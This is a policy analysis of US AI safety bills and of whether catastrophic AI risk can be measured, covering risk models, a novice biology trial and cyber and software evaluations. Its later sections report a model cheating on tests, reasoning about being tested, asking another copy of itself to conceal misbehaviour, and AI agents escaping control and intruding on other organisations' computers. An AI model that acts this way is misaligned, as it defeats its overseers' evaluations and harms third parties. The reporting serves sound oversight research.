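Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that, judging by the incidents leading developers had disclosed by November, AI had not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge would therefore have no earlier case of that size to compare with the government's forecast. The lack of such a case doesn't show that the threshold is too high, since the power is meant to prevent the first one.

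Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if the draft would be a strong enough law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

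### A duty of care, binding standards and voluntary pledges

Senators were considering a different approach in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators were debating a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Developers could fairly object, as they could to SB 1047, that nobody knows in advance what an official or a judge will consider reasonable. But a duty of care handles a careless developer with a profitable model better than the FRONTIER Act's test does. Under Judge Hand's formula for negligence, the careless developer would have to buy the $100 million safeguards, however profitable its model was, because they would prevent $891 million of expected loss. The Senate version would also let the government ask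 for proof before anyone was hurt, while negligence suits usually follow an injury.

On 16 September, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control, 20 organisations and several individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

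The letter says who should decide how much risk to accept, but not what the standards should measure or how strict they should be. Someone who shares Schuett and colleagues' doubts about what regulators know would expect the first binding standards to be vague or soon out of date. The government could begin with things it can check quickly, such as whether a company protects its model weights as well as the best of its rivals does. The EPA's experience suggests such rules can work without an estimate of harm, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even the best of them may not be very good at protecting weights.

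CNA reports that the Trump administration has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary industry pledges. Relying on pledges avoids writing a bad measure into law, but a company can drop them when they become expensive, which is when the public needs them most. The coalition similarly objects in its letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

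### After the November elections

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

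None of the reported changes concerns the benefit-risk test. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and could amend the definition then.

Some of the competing proposals would regulate capabilities without any estimate of harm. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public from AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secure systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. An engineer can test whether a system keeps running, but speeding up research is a matter of degree, so the sponsors will need to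 set a threshold. A pause would also be far more burdensome than a reporting duty, so on Bommasani and colleagues' view it would need much stronger evidence.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST, the federal standards institute, lead the testing of models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for companies that violate them.

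The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Unless Congress and the president agree on a law, the Commerce Department can try to use its export powers again, and it has told Anthropic that it may do so.

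## Whether the harms named in AI laws can be measured

The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test needs an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice also require developers to assess such risks, but neither explains how to calculate them. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

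The yearly risks of one in 100 and one in 10,000 in the example of the two virus-testing companies were made up. A regulator could start estimating real risks by testing what a model can do, but would also need several numbers that no test provides.

### From a test score to a probability

Suppose a model beats most specialists in a written virology exam. The score is a measurement, but to connect it with California's threshold of more than 50 casualties, an analyst has to estimate how many people would try to use the model for an attack, how many would get past its safeguards, how much its help would improve their chances, and how often an attack would cause that many casualties. The figures in this table are invented, but the sources are the ones an analyst would have to use.

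| Estimate | Low | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 1 | 10 | Intelligence reports and judgement |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | 50% | Break-in attempts by testers, then judgement about real attackers |
| Added chance of making a working weapon | 0.1% | 2% | Trials with harmless substitutes, then judgement |
| Share of attacks with more than 50 casualties | 10% | 50% | Past attacks, disease models and judgement |
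| Extra attacks of that size per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | The four rows multiplied |

None of the four ranges is absurdly wide, but the highest result is 5,000 times the lowest. If the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and under common statistical assumptions the range shrinks to a factor of about 80. But the errors may well be related, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models assume independence anyway, with little justification.

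The exam score isn't in the table. It affects only the third row, and only after someone has judged what a high score means for a person working in a laboratory. Reactor engineers also multiplied probabilities, but they could count how often pumps failed.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit that a company or regulator might set. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen.

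They consider risk thresholds better in principle. A regulator can express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, which helps it direct safety spending to the larger danger. A company that commits to a threshold in advance also finds it harder to decide later that the risk it has found is acceptable. The company remains free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions, not determine them. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and analysts may overlook some of them. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society. Companies also benefit from low estimates and can easily produce them, because the estimates depend so much on judgement. Giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor would partly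 remedy this, since nobody could then adjust the whole calculation to reach a convenient answer.

Their compromise is to work backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability. Suppose a regulator accepts one extra attack with more than 50 casualties every 1,000 years. Analysts estimate that three people a year would attempt an attack, that 20% of them would get past the safeguards, and that 30% of attacks would cause that many casualties. The model may add at most about 0.6 percentage points to an attacker's chance of making a weapon. Testers would look for the capability that adds about that much, and it would become the trigger for stronger safeguards. Expert opinion and sound engineering practice could still move the trigger. If a later estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to tell the regulator or run more tests, but release would not be banned automatically.

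This is sensible advice, although a company could use the same flexibility to ignore an inconvenient estimate. Requiring the company to give the regulator the estimate and explain any departure from it would help. The regulator also cannot simply copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

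### Attempts to calculate the risk

Since 2024, researchers have tried to produce the missing numbers, mostly for cybercrime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) covers one step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. The researchers showed security experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve, then asked how likely the group was to succeed with that model's help. They repeated the question with harder tasks and so linked test scores to probabilities.

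Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole attacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They calculate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimate these figures without AI, then estimate how each would change if attackers had a model with a given test score. For example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised the number of gangs by 20%, their attempts by 25%, their success rate by 20% and the damage per success by 10%, the total would almost double to $99 million.

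Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven, their estimates of expected damage rose when attackers had the best AI then available. The estimates fell in the other two, partly because of how the researchers had obtained them. They had invited 43 security experts and nine had accepted, enough to cover one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible figures.

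In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, some more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed, especially about the number of attackers and the damage. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently after overlooking the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise defends quantified estimates but warns that they are only as valid as their assumptions.

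These models also don't measure the harm in the laws, because they estimate yearly damage from many attacks, whereas California's threshold applies to a single incident. The imaginary gangs could cause $99 million of damage every year without coming close to $1 billion in one attack.

Nobody can yet check such a model against the events it is meant to predict. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the AI catastrophes have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the model. The EU's judges made a similar point about waiting for proof of harm from virginiamycin. Most current models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they may understate the total, a serious fault in a number meant to show that a product is safe.

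Rough models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating total damage. If several rough models with different assumptions all show that protecting an AI model's weights prevents more damage than filtering requests, a regulator can reasonably start with the weights, even if the estimates of total damage differ.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure one link in the chain directly by giving AI to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them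 to have internet access and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the result is compatible with a success rate between 1.6% and 17% with it. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that there is no danger.

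Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it fits the finding that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and they make a tenfold improvement look unlikely. Participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

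The trial also tested the experts' judgement, on which the risk models depend. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and the second was about five times the actual rate.

A more precise trial would have to be much larger. Researchers would need roughly 640 participants to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6% by ordinary statistical standards. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improved. The models used in the existing trial were out of date before its results appeared. As more people use AI in ordinary laboratory work, it will become harder to measure how they perform without it.

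Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial is therefore evidence for only part of the third row of the table. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Yet one of the virus-testing companies had chosen help for trained biologists as its trigger.

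### Simulated attacks and a disputed score

Tests without human participants are faster. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built a simulated company network in which an intruder must complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI reports that a newer version of the same model later succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed the attack on a second network, which the first version had failed to do.

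These results show that the model can carry out a long attack with little human help, but not how often it would succeed against a real company, because the imitation network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

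A test can also produce different results for the same model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other publicly available model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model sometimes extracted information about the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

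| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It still concluded, from other test results provided by OpenAI and the general trend in AI abilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement rather than a result of the test. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

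A regulator could apply one scoring rule to every model, but the right rule depends on the harm. Cheating should count as failure in a test of whether a model can replace an honest programmer. Finding a way around the rules is part of the skill of breaking into computers, though, so counting it as failure in a test of that skill may hide the danger.

### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without being programmed to.

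Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to disobey an instruction and it obeys every time. They could normally be 95% confident that it disobeys less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognises 900 of the situations as tests and obeys for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and they support 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3%. The testers may not know which 100 those are, or even that the model recognised any of the tests.

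METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer observed violations could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding them, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

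When a model passes a capability test, it matters less whether it recognised the test. A model that takes over the imitation network by legitimate means has the necessary skills either way. A model that fails may lack the skills, but it may also have run out of computing time or held back. A success is therefore good evidence of a hazard, while a failure is weaker evidence that there is none.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

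In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. None of these intrusions is reported to have come close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they show that some of the steps that could lead to one of the harms in California's law have happened outside the laboratory.

Five intrusions do not yet give a probability, because the public does not know how many runs there were. Five in 10,000 would be alarming, while five in 100 million might point to a rare fault. Jackson and colleagues describe other gaps in incident records. Databases often record that something happened but not which capabilities the AI used. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and it can be hard to separate the AI's contribution from that of the people using it.

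The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a dangerous technology can go several years without one. Models change so quickly that last year's safety record is a poor guide to the risk from this year's models.

A regulator could learn more by counting smaller failures. If developers reported the total number of runs, how often an agent left its permitted environment, how often it then reached an outside system and how often somebody stopped it, analysts could estimate the likelihood of each step separately.

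### Company thresholds as a substitute

For now, companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of measuring risk. OpenAI's safety framework defines a "High" capability as one that could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found little detail about how OpenAI determines the severity or probability of these harms, and criticised the company for analysing risks only after deciding which to track.

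Anthropic's policy has used similar language for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Opus 4 was one of the models available to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial that summer. The trial was too small to exclude the possibility Anthropic had acted on, so its result doesn't show that the company was wrong. Even a precise result might not have settled the matter, because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no agreement on how much help to novices is "meaningful". Nobody can say whether making them 1.42 times as likely to succeed would count. A regulator that copied Anthropic's wording into law would have to set a threshold itself or leave each developer to decide what "significantly" means.

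### What a binding standard could use now

The available measures can support some legal duties but not others.

| Measure | Duty it could support now | Use it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a specified capability test | Stronger safeguards once a model passes | Proof that a model that fails is safe |
| Trials with people | Regular checks on whether tests and experts predict real help to attackers | Approval of every new model |
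| Counts of intrusions and near misses | Compulsory reporting, with the number of runs | A maximum yearly rate |
| Estimated probability of a catastrophe | Disclosure of the estimate and its assumptions | A pass-or-fail limit |

The first row is the most promising basis for a binding technical standard. A law could require protected weights and monitored use for any model that can take over a specified practice network. The regulator would not need to estimate how many attacks this prevents, just as the EPA did not need to count cancers to set limits based on the best plants. It would still have to judge whether the safeguards were worth their cost.

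Whether the law covered a model would depend heavily on the details of the test. Suppose the law applied to models that succeed in at least half of their attempts. In a test with ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would fall short 38% of the time. A developer that ran the test three times on such a model and reported only the lowest score would escape the duty about 75% of the time. The standard would therefore have to require many more attempts and the reporting of every result. It would also have to require a new test whenever the developer substantially changed the model, and fix the computing budget, because AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest budget AISI tried.

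The practice network would go out of date too. AISI already expects networks without defences to become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another. A legislature could let an agency choose the test and require the agency to publish a replacement on a fixed schedule. But no such test could provide the probability of a catastrophe, which the FRONTIER Act would require.
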